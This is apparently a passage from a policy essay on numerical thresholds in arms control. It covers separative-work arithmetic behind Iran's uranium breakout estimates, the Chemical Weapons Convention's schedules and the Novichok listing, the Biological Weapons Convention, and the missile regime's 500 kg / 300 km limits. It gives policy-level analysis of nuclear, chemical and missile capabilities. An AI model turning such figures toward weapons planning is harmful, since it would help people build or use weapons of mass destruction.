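Equal steps in enrichment therefore take very unequal amounts of work. Going from natural uranium to 30 percent takes about 4,980 units, the next 30 points take about 240, and the last 30 about 135. Most of the work is removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, but that number falls to 26 at 3.67 percent enrichment and to four at 20 percent. Making fuel for an ordinary power reactor takes more than half of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

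### Working back from a year

Dividing the remaining enrichment work by the plant's yearly output gives an estimate of breakout time, but the plant's design also matters. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated breakout with a typical first-generation machine, including batch recycling, in which operators pass uranium through the same cascades more than once. The basic division still shows that diplomats can bargain over the number of machines and how much of the work a state has already done.

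Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type. It could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the restrictions meant that for at least ten years Iran would have needed at least a year to produce the material for one weapon at its declared plants.

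A rough calculation gives about the same answer. If each IR-1 delivers 0.9 units a year, a plausible figure for an early design, then 5,060 of them deliver about 4,550 units a year and take 14 months to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium. Starting from the permitted stock shortens this, because enriching its roughly 203 kg of uranium to 3.67 percent has already taken about 940 units of work. The remaining 4,400 or so units would take just under twelve months.

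The real estimate was more complicated because rearranging the cascades would add time, while richer tails would reduce the work but require more uranium. With tails of 0.4 percent, for example, the work from natural uranium falls to about 4,700 units, but the feed rises from six tonnes to eight.

The same arithmetic shows why the deal needed all three limits. With the same 5,060 machines but no cap on the stockpile, Iran could have accumulated 740 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent and cut the breakout time to about five months. If it had enriched the permitted 300 kg to 20 percent, it would have needed about six weeks. With 20,000 IR-1s and the other two limits in place, it would have needed about three months.

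The negotiators aimed for a one-year breakout time but did not make it a term of the deal. An earlier version of the Congressional Research Service paper notes that the agreement "does not explicitly mandate such a timeline". Inspectors had to count centrifuges, weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but they did not have to certify how many months breakout would take. Iran would have broken the agreement by holding 310 kg even if its breakout time had stayed above a year.

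The estimate also rested on assumptions that inspectors could not check, including that Iran would use its declared plants. It covered only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb, because American intelligence agencies thought that Iran could make the rest of the weapon at the same time, also in about a year. The limits were temporary, and the first were due to expire in January 2026.

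Another assumption, that Iranian engineers had little experience with more advanced centrifuges, failed sooner. President Trump ended American participation in May 2018, and in July 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits, partly by running these machines. State Department officials later told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran returned to its obligations, its breakout time would lengthen but would no longer reach a year. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, explained that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient centrifuges for a breakout. Iran could dismantle the new centrifuges and ship out the uranium, but its engineers would still know how to run them, so the same limits would result in a shorter breakout time than in 2015.

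### Different meanings of "breakout"

By 2023, published estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen to days. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, put it at 12 days in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023), assuming Iran used three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges. This estimate covers only the time needed to enrich the uranium.

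The institute repeated the twelve-day figure that September, specifying 40 kg of 60 percent uranium as the feed. That feed contains only 24 kg of uranium-235, so the institute must have assumed a bomb that needs slightly less than the IAEA's 25 kg. Twelve days is plausible once a state has such feed, because even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed by the 2015 deal, each doing 0.9 units of enrichment work a year, could do the remaining 62 units in about five days.

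Bernard reported the September estimate for the Algemeiner, a Jewish newspaper, in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*. The article's first sentence correctly gives 12 days as the time Iran would need to make enough fuel for a weapon, but the headline gives it as the time Iran could need to have the weapon itself.

The same institute had published an even shorter time a year earlier. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, argued that Iran did not need to enrich further, because it could make an explosive directly from 60 percent uranium. Iran then had 43.1 kg of this material, containing just over one significant quantity of uranium-235. They added that enriching it to 90 percent would take a few weeks. The headline figure rose from zero days in 2022 to 12 days in 2023, although Iran's stock had grown, because the 2022 figure counted any uranium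 that could explode and the 2023 figure counted only weapons-grade uranium.

Other estimates from these years also covered only the time needed to produce the fissile material. *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, published by the United States Institute of Peace in December 2024, cites experts who thought ten days was possible. In May 2025 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week".

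A much longer estimate appeared on 4 May 2026, when Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a nuclear weapon. The agencies had reached that estimate after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and two months of further war in 2026 had not changed it. The estimate covers both making the fissile material and building a bomb. The reporters did not call it breakout time, but Israel National News did when it summarised their story the same day.

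According to the Reuters story, before June 2025 the agencies had put the time to make the material and build a bomb at three to six months. Their estimate after the bombing was "nine months to a year", so by their reckoning the attacks added about six months. Comparing the later estimate with the earlier figure of "less than one week" greatly overstates the setback, because that figure covers only the time to make the material.

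A bomb that a missile can carry takes longer still to build. In 2022 Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran could test a device or deploy a crude weapon within six months, but would need one to two years to put nuclear weapons on ballistic missiles. So in one short article, the time for the same state at the same moment could be zero, a few weeks, six months or two years, depending on what the state was supposed to have produced.

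### How many bombs' worth

The short estimates depend on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), this stock was 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records.

If all of it is at 60 percent, it contains 264.5 kg of uranium-235:

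440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

This matches the warning by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs. Grossi also said that this did not mean Iran had a bomb (Liechtenstein, 2025, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*).

Confusing the weight of uranium hexafluoride with the weight of the uranium in it can change the number of significant quantities considerably. The Congressional Research Service gives the figure as 440.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride, but the IAEA's figure is for the uranium alone. Fluorine makes up about a third of the compound's weight, so if the Congressional Research Service's wording were correct, Iran would have only about seven significant quantities.

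The assumed design of the weapon matters more. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), estimates that over 400 kg could be enough for eight or nine bomb cores, or 20 to 22 warheads if Iran used its capabilities to the full. The higher estimate implies about half a significant quantity per warhead, well within what the American critics of the IAEA's figure think a skilled team could manage.

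Iran also had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent, which contained at most 37 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and 75 kg in uranium enriched to less than that. Iran's stock was therefore about one and a half significant quantities if it was enriched to exactly 20 percent, but only about half of one if it was slightly below.

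### An estimate without inputs

The IAEA has not been able to verify the 60 percent stock since the attacks began. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites, but Iran never let them into the bombed ones, and on 20 November it declared the agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

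The IAEA told its board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It also could not tell how many centrifuges Iran had, because since February 2021, before the bombing, it had not seen the workshops that make and assemble them. The IAEA has said it will never be able to recover its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran produced while the agency's monitoring equipment was gone.

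Inspectors have also never entered the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Later that month the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched stock for a year and a half. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

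Some indirect evidence remains. Grossi said in March 2026 that more than half of the stock was at Isfahan. Iran's foreign minister said that month that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. But in February the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored the material, and it could not inspect the site.

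To calculate a breakout time, analysts need the amount and enrichment of the feed and the number and type of centrifuges. The result is very sensitive to these inputs, and nobody outside Iran can now verify any of them. A hidden workshop with 200 IR-1 centrifuges would deliver about 180 separative work units a year, so with 49 kg of the 60 percent material it could in principle produce one significant quantity in about four months. If Iran has no working cascade, or cannot reach the uranium, the calculation gives no breakout time.

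The estimate of nine months to a year must therefore rest largely on judgement about how quickly Iran could recover its material and rebuild, and the public cannot check it. Estimates already varied widely after the first attacks. PISM reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could restore its nuclear capabilities in three to four months, the CIA thought a first warhead would take at least 12 to 24 months, and some outside experts favoured 8 to 12 months. Separative work also does not measure the effect of losing nuclear scientists. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Slattery and colleagues that Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists had made it considerably less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

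The attacks probably lengthened the true breakout time by wrecking the known enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had allowed outsiders to estimate it.

### What a single figure leaves out

Critics had objected to the measure well before the war, and their most serious concern was secret sites. The one-year estimate, the best-known number in the negotiations, covered only declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to make bomb material in secret ones.

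Breakout time also excludes the work of building the weapon. This omission matters more when a state does some of that work before making its material, because diversion then gives less warning. *Steps to Weaponization*, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that Iran could do the initial assembly work in small, ordinary-looking buildings and might move its weapons-grade uranium only about two months before the bombs were ready. Inspectors would probably notice that move, but by then little work would remain. On the other hand, IAEA reports have indicated that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system, so a breakout time of a few days can also make a state look closer to a bomb than it is.

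Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran's breakout time at under a week, while American intelligence agencies publicly assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Both could be true, because a state may want to be able to build a bomb without wanting to build one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons as a spectrum of technologies and skills. At the low end, a country might have a uranium mine and a research reactor. At the high end, it might have large enrichment plants, experts in the relevant explosives and suitable missiles. Breakout time measures only the part of this capacity that involves fissile material.

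In a 2021 email to the Congressional Research Service, a State Department official defended breakout as "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals and a framework for negotiating technical limits on enrichment. The estimate was unclassified, so officials could discuss it openly. American and IAEA officials said both before and after the deal took effect that they were confident of detecting a breakout at either declared or secret plants. Separate provisions of the deal helped with detection, including continuous monitoring of the equipment used to make centrifuge rotors.

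This is a good defence of breakout time as a way of designing limits. Breakout time let negotiators trade centrifuges against kilograms of enriched uranium on a common scale, and other parts of the agreement could deal with what it left out. The defence does not justify using the same figure to judge how dangerous a country is or when to attack it. Governments have wanted numbers for that purpose too, as when Israel drew a public red line on Iranian enrichment in 2012.

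A government deciding whether to act can use only the part of the breakout time that remains after a diversion is detected. If inspectors need a month to discover the diversion, a breakout time of a year leaves eleven months for diplomacy, sanctions or military preparation. With a breakout time of 12 days, or even six, no time would remain. The institute behind the 12-day estimate warned that inspectors might not detect such a breakout promptly if Iran delayed their access. Once Iran's breakout time had fallen to a week or two, further reductions made little difference to the warning other states could expect. Those states depended on evidence of what Iran intended and whether it was building a device, which breakout time does not measure.

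## A ban by purpose with lists for inspection: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, defines a chemical weapon partly by intent, which breakout time ignores. Its negotiators had little choice, because banning toxic chemicals outright would have shut down ordinary factories that use them to make plastics, dyes, pesticides and medicines, and banning a fixed list of war gases would have left out any invented later.

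One article of the convention bans chemical weapons by purpose and names no chemicals. The lists of chemicals and the quantities in the annexes determine what governments must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and which sites its inspectors routinely visit.

### What counts as a chemical weapon

Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend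 on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

A waterworks can legally keep a cylinder of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same cylinder is a chemical weapon if an army intends to gas people with it. The ban applies even though chlorine is on none of the convention's lists.

The condition about types and quantities lets outsiders check more than a government's stated purpose. Suppose a state holds 300 kg of a nerve agent and says it is for testing gas masks. If the tests use only a few grams a year, the stock does not fit the purpose, and the state is in breach. But Article II sets no numerical limit, so someone has to compare the amount held with the amount needed in each case.

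Article II uses a number to define a weapons factory. The definition includes any plant built since 1946 to make a chemical that could serve as a weapon and whose peaceful uses in that country require no more than one tonne a year. States must declare such plants even if the chemical is not on any list.

### Three schedules

The lists, called schedules, are in an annex to the treaty and identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

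Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 because factories use so much of it. Because the schedules balance danger against ordinary trade, a chemical's schedule is a poor guide to how lethal it is.

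The table gives the main annual thresholds for a single site. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to making, processing or consuming a chemical, while those for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals apply only to making it.

| Chemical | Declare the site | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except under 100 g for research or medicine | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
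| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, in total | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| One unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

The annexes give no calculation for these figures. The Schedule 2 values are all powers of ten in kilograms, and the threshold for declaring a site is a tenth of the threshold for inspecting it, according to the UK government's guidance for British firms, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Exceeding either threshold is not a violation. A company may make 5,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical as long as its government declares the plant and allows inspections.

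Schedule 1 also has legal limits. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must make most of them at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and those larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres in total. Vessel volume is a useful proxy because inspectors can measure it even when the plant is idle. A stock below the one-tonne limit is still illegal if the state has no permitted purpose for it, as with the 300 kg in the gas-mask example.

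### When a chemical is part of a mixture

Many factories handle listed chemicals only in diluted form. The treaty requires declarations of these mixtures only where the total weight of the chemical and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. It left the details to later guidelines.

OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) exempted from declaration any mixture containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or an ingredient on Schedule 2. The exemption applies regardless of total weight. A firm that buys and uses 1,000 tonnes of a 30 percent solution of a Schedule 2 ingredient handles 300 tonnes of the chemical and declares nothing, while a firm that uses 3 tonnes of a 35 percent solution handles just over one tonne and must declare it.

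Agreeing on a concentration limit for the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 took much longer. In 2000 the member states asked for scientific advice so that they could decide the following year, but they did not agree until December 2009. OPCW's *Guidelines regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A* Chemicals* (2009) exempt mixtures of 1 percent or less from declaration. Mixtures above 1 and up to 10 percent are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical is below the inspection threshold, which is one tonne for all of these chemicals except BZ. With a 5 percent mixture, for example, a plant that uses 15 tonnes a year (750 kg of the chemical) does not have to declare it, but a plant that uses 25 tonnes (1,250 kg) does.

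This rule does take account of weight, but governments have been slow to apply it. More than 13 years after the decision, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the concentration at which US firms must declare these mixtures. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking governments, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), whether they had put the rule into national law.

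### One plant through the rules

An imaginary plant makes a dye solvent that is one of the ingredients on Schedule 2. In 2025 it makes 600 kg and has nothing to declare. It then wins an order for 15 tonnes, to be made in 2026. Its government must tell the OPCW about the planned production at least 60 days before 2026 begins, or five days before work starts if the order comes after that deadline. By the end of March 2027, the government must report how much the plant made and for what purposes.

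Because 15 tonnes exceeds the ten-tonne threshold, inspectors must visit within a year of the first declaration. They give the government at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for 96 hours. They check that production matches the declaration, that nobody has diverted the solvent to weapons, and that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. To do this, they read records, follow the pipes from the feed tanks through the reaction vessels to storage, and take samples. They also assess how risky the site is and can return at unpredictable times, up to twice a year. If output falls to 600 kg in 2027, the plant remains open to inspection until the end of 2029, because the rule counts output from the previous three years.

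Suppose the same company has another site that makes 500 tonnes a year of an unlisted food preservative. That site goes on a separate register with its address, main activities and approximate output. Inspectors choose among such sites partly at random, give five days' notice and stay for at most a day. They see records only if the host government agrees this would help.

Inspections for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals are rare. For the two categories combined, the yearly limit for a country is three inspections plus 5 percent of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can receive at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 sites reaches the maximum of 20, so its average site is inspected at most once every 50 years.

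Sampling is also limited because the treaty directs inspectors to look for undeclared chemicals that are on the schedules. A new nerve agent that is not on the schedules would be illegal under Article II, but the routine tests are not designed to find it.

### Salisbury and the first change to the lists

Soviet chemists had already developed such agents, the Novichoks, during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the schedules because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting other countries to a new class of weapon. Would-be producers, as well as inspectors, can learn from a published schedule which chemicals are dangerous, so governments were least willing to list the most sensitive agents.

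Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published the structures of several Novichoks in a memoir. Kelle, a former OPCW official, recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011 but found no information they could verify. The schedules did not cover most of these agents, though Kelle notes that some already fell under a broad family on Schedule 2.

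On 4 March 2018 a Novichok poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter. That summer Dawn Sturgess, of nearby Amesbury, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The attack was a use of chemical weapons under Article II whether or not the agent was on a schedule. But because it was not on one, states did not have to declare laboratories that made it, and inspectors had no routine reason to visit them.

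The convention has two revision procedures. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which a majority votes in favour and nobody votes against, followed by ratification by every state that voted for it. Changes to the schedules, and other technical or administrative changes to most of the annexes, follow a faster route:

1. A member state sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
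2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
3. The recommendation becomes final if no state objects within another 90 days.
4. If a state objects, the annual conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces it, without ratification.

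One state can therefore delay a change but cannot veto it, and if the change is adopted, that state must comply or leave the treaty. In 1999, states used this route to drop the 30 days' notice required for sending another country 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes. They did not change the schedules themselves until after the Salisbury poisoning.

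In April 2018 several governments, including Russia's, suggested that OPCW staff draft a change to the treaty's schedules. Only a member state could propose one, and none did until October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia submitted a rival five-part proposal on 30 November. Two parts covered a few members of the same families, and a third added a single Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated group that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The fifth covered 14 compounds that some publications had described as Novichoks.

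The council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019, with Russia standing aside, and rejected the Russian package in February. OPCW staff had found that its fifth element did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the full conference. Russia dropped the disputed element in September. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

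The change took about 20 months from the first formal proposal. It would have taken about 14 if nobody had objected and every stage had used its full time. This is quick for a treaty with 193 members, especially since Russia, the main suspect, agreed to the result. But states began the process only after somebody had died, and by then they had waited more than 20 years.

The convention also had no explicit rules for declarations after a change to the schedules, so OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) adapted its existing rules. A state that was already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared facility, and meant to continue in 2021, had until 2 October 2020 to declare the facility. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that states did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, Russia had announced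 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

### Families or single compounds

The two proposals differed on what a schedule entry should cover. The joint proposal defined each family by a common structure with parts that could vary. Kelle estimates that these families include about 300 billion possible chemicals, even when counting only the simpler variations. Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven chemicals.

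A family entry is hard to evade with a small change to a molecule. It can also cover a secret chemical agent without identifying it, and the examples that the three sponsors gave had not appeared in earlier publications about Novichoks. But some of those 300 billion chemicals may not be very toxic, as Russia complained. Families are also harder to use, because a customs officer can look up a single compound by its registry number but needs a chemist or special software to decide whether an unfamiliar chemical belongs to a family. The OPCW's handbook is meant to help by naming individual chemicals. The 2024 edition lists 2,236 that states had declared by the end of 2023, according to *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the CWC.

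The final text mixed the two approaches. Entries 13 and 14 cover the broad Novichok families, entry 15 is Russia's single Novichok, and entry 16 covers two families of carbamates. In April 2020, before the change took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that entry 15 left out the compound's close relatives and that another Novichok family was missing. They wanted states to add both.

On 20 August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia, and doctors in Berlin later treated him for suspected poisoning. Germany asked the OPCW for help (OPCW, *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out*, 2020). Laboratories found a nerve agent in Navalny's blood and urine that resembled the chemicals in entries 14 and 15. In October, four months after the new entries took effect, the OPCW reported that the agent was not on any schedule.

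This is strong evidence that the warning about gaps was right, and that an agent can easily fall just outside an entry that covers a single compound. Kelle concludes more broadly that no list will ever be complete. Even so, adding the missing families would make evasion harder, since a producer would have to find an agent that differed more from the known ones.

The Navalny case also showed how hard it is to enforce a ban by purpose when the evidence is in the suspected state's territory. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used the treaty's consultation procedure to put questions to Russia. Russia replied with lengthy documents that did not answer them, and accused four European governments of misusing the treaty. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, whether or not the site has listed chemicals. No state had requested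 one by 2022, when Kelle's study appeared. Kelle doubted that an inspection could prove who had poisoned Navalny and expected it to deepen the divisions among members.

### The law-enforcement exception

A ban by purpose also depends on agreement about the permitted purposes. The longest dispute over them concerns chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and opioids related to fentanyl. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing a fentanyl derivative into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding about 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most from the chemical.

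The convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends, and it bans their use as a method of warfare. Tear gas fits this definition, but a drug that leaves people unconscious and may stop their breathing does not. But the word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. On a permissive reading, police may use other toxic chemicals, as long as the types and quantities fit the task.

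The opposing view is that an aerosol can never be of a type and quantity that fits law enforcement, because nobody can adjust the dose for each person in a crowded theatre and watch their breathing, as an anaesthetist does with a patient. Supporters of a restriction also feared that a state could develop and stockpile such weapons for its police and then use them in war. The schedules rule out law enforcement use only for Schedule 1 chemicals, and most of the drugs in dispute are on no schedule.

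In December 2021 the annual conference voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia and other opponents objected that the decision in effect amended the treaty without following the amendment procedure. The objection has some merit, because the vote narrowed an exception that the negotiators had left open. But member states have to interpret a purpose clause somehow, and otherwise each government would have decided for itself what its police could spray. The decision contains no list of chemicals or quantity limit, and it does not cover other ways of delivering them.

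### The Biological Weapons Convention: a purpose clause alone

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, uses almost the same test. States must never develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty also bans weapons designed to deliver these agents or toxins. It has no schedules, thresholds or inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

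Quantities are omitted partly because organisms multiply. A laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial in days or weeks, so the weight of what it holds today is a poor guide to what it could soon have. Vaccine factories and weapons plants can also use much the same equipment.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Without declarations or routine visits, other governments had to rely on intelligence and defectors to learn about it. Lists might not have stopped the programme, since a determined state can also hide undeclared sites from inspectors. From 1995 member states negotiated a protocol to add declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial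 and defence secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both cover ricin, a poison from castor beans. The chemical convention lists it in Schedule 1, so a facility that produces 150 g a year for medical research needs its government's approval and must accept inspections. Under the biological convention, the only test is whether the research justifies the amount, and nobody has the job of checking. Accusations then depend on why a laboratory is doing its work, and the same might happen under a purpose clause for AI research.

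In 2018, after Russia accused it of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, Georgia let foreign experts visit the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi. Kelle suggests that similar visits might help with suspicions about Novichok nerve agents. But such visits require the accused state's consent, and under that convention visitors have no declared quantities to check their findings against.

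## Missile range and payload limits

Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime on 16 April 1987 to make nuclear-capable missiles harder to buy. Because an exporter cannot know what a customer will eventually mount on a rocket, the seven governments restricted sales of any unmanned vehicle able to carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The regime added a purpose test six years later, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had both numerical thresholds and a purpose test from the start.

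### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

*U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) describes two developments that worried American officials by the early 1980s. The Soviet Union was selling Scud-B missiles with a 280 km range to Arab states. Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were building their own rockets with parts and know-how from industrialised countries, some of it bought as civilian goods. The Reagan administration decided in November 1982 to restrain this trade and negotiated with six allies from 1983 to 1987.

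Richard Speier, a Defense Department official who took part in those talks, gave a reason for each figure in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1997). A relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg, and 300 km is "the strategic distance in the most compact theaters" where anyone might use nuclear missiles. According to Bowen, this meant mainly the Middle East, where Fetter (1991) counted nine countries with missile programmes.

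The payload figure therefore reflects the weight of an inexperienced designer's bomb. Experienced nuclear powers build warheads far lighter than 500 kg, so they could put one on a missile with a payload well below the limit. Like the IAEA's significant quantity, the figure depends on an assumption about the designer's skill. The assumption was reasonable here because the countries most likely to import missiles had yet to build a first bomb.

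Other sources explain the range figure differently. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, cites a Canadian government release that gives the same geographical reason but adds that 300 km was "convenient, workable, and achievable" as a basis for export controls. Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* traces the figure to the performance of the Scud. These accounts are compatible. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), the missile analyst Tom Karako says the Scud was really the only widespread ballistic missile that met the criteria in 1987. A much higher range limit would not have covered it. Speier's account is first-hand, but an existing weapon probably influenced the choice, as the Hawkins class did for cruisers.

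The negotiators left out crewed aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can carry a nuclear weapon farther than a Scud can. At the launch of the controls, an American official said this was because missiles offered more speed and surprise, and because governments had no feasible way to impose similar controls on an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

The regime covered rockets for launching satellites because their technology is almost identical to that of ballistic missiles. The United States needed about 18 months to persuade all its partners of this. The guidelines, printed in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), promise not to impede national space programmes "as long as such programs could not contribute to nuclear weapons delivery systems". Since almost any large rocket could contribute, the promise gave little assurance to a country that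 did not already have one. France interpreted the promise more broadly and considered selling rocket-engine technology to India and Brazil, until the United States persuaded it not to approve the sales.

### Trading payload for range

The MTCR's current control list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), defines range as the greatest distance a vehicle can travel in stable flight, measured along the ground beneath its path. Governments must assume full fuel tanks. For a rocket, they use the trajectory that takes it furthest in still air. For a drone or cruise missile, they use a one-way trip on the most fuel-efficient flight profile, and they ignore operating restrictions and the reach of radio links. A surveillance drone that can fly 200 km out and back, controlled by a radio that reaches only 150 km, therefore has a range of about 400 km.

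Payload is all the mass a vehicle can carry or deliver that is not used to keep it flying. It includes the warhead, its fuzes and any mountings removable without damaging the structure. A ballistic missile's re-entry vehicle counts in full, including its guidance equipment, if it separates in flight, but only its contents and removable parts count if it stays attached. Two missiles with the same explosive charge can therefore have different payloads.

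A buyer can also change the warhead after delivery, so the Annex requires governments reviewing a sale to consider the ability to trade range against payload.

The Scud-B shows why they need to. With its usual warhead of about a tonne, it flies 280 km, so on a literal reading it falls 20 km short of the line. It weighs about 5.9 tonnes at launch, of which about 3.8 tonnes is propellant. The speed a rocket gains is proportional to the logarithm of its full weight divided by its weight with empty tanks:

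ln(5.9 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 1.03 with the usual warhead;

ln(5.4 ÷ 1.6) ≈ 1.22 with a warhead 500 kg lighter.

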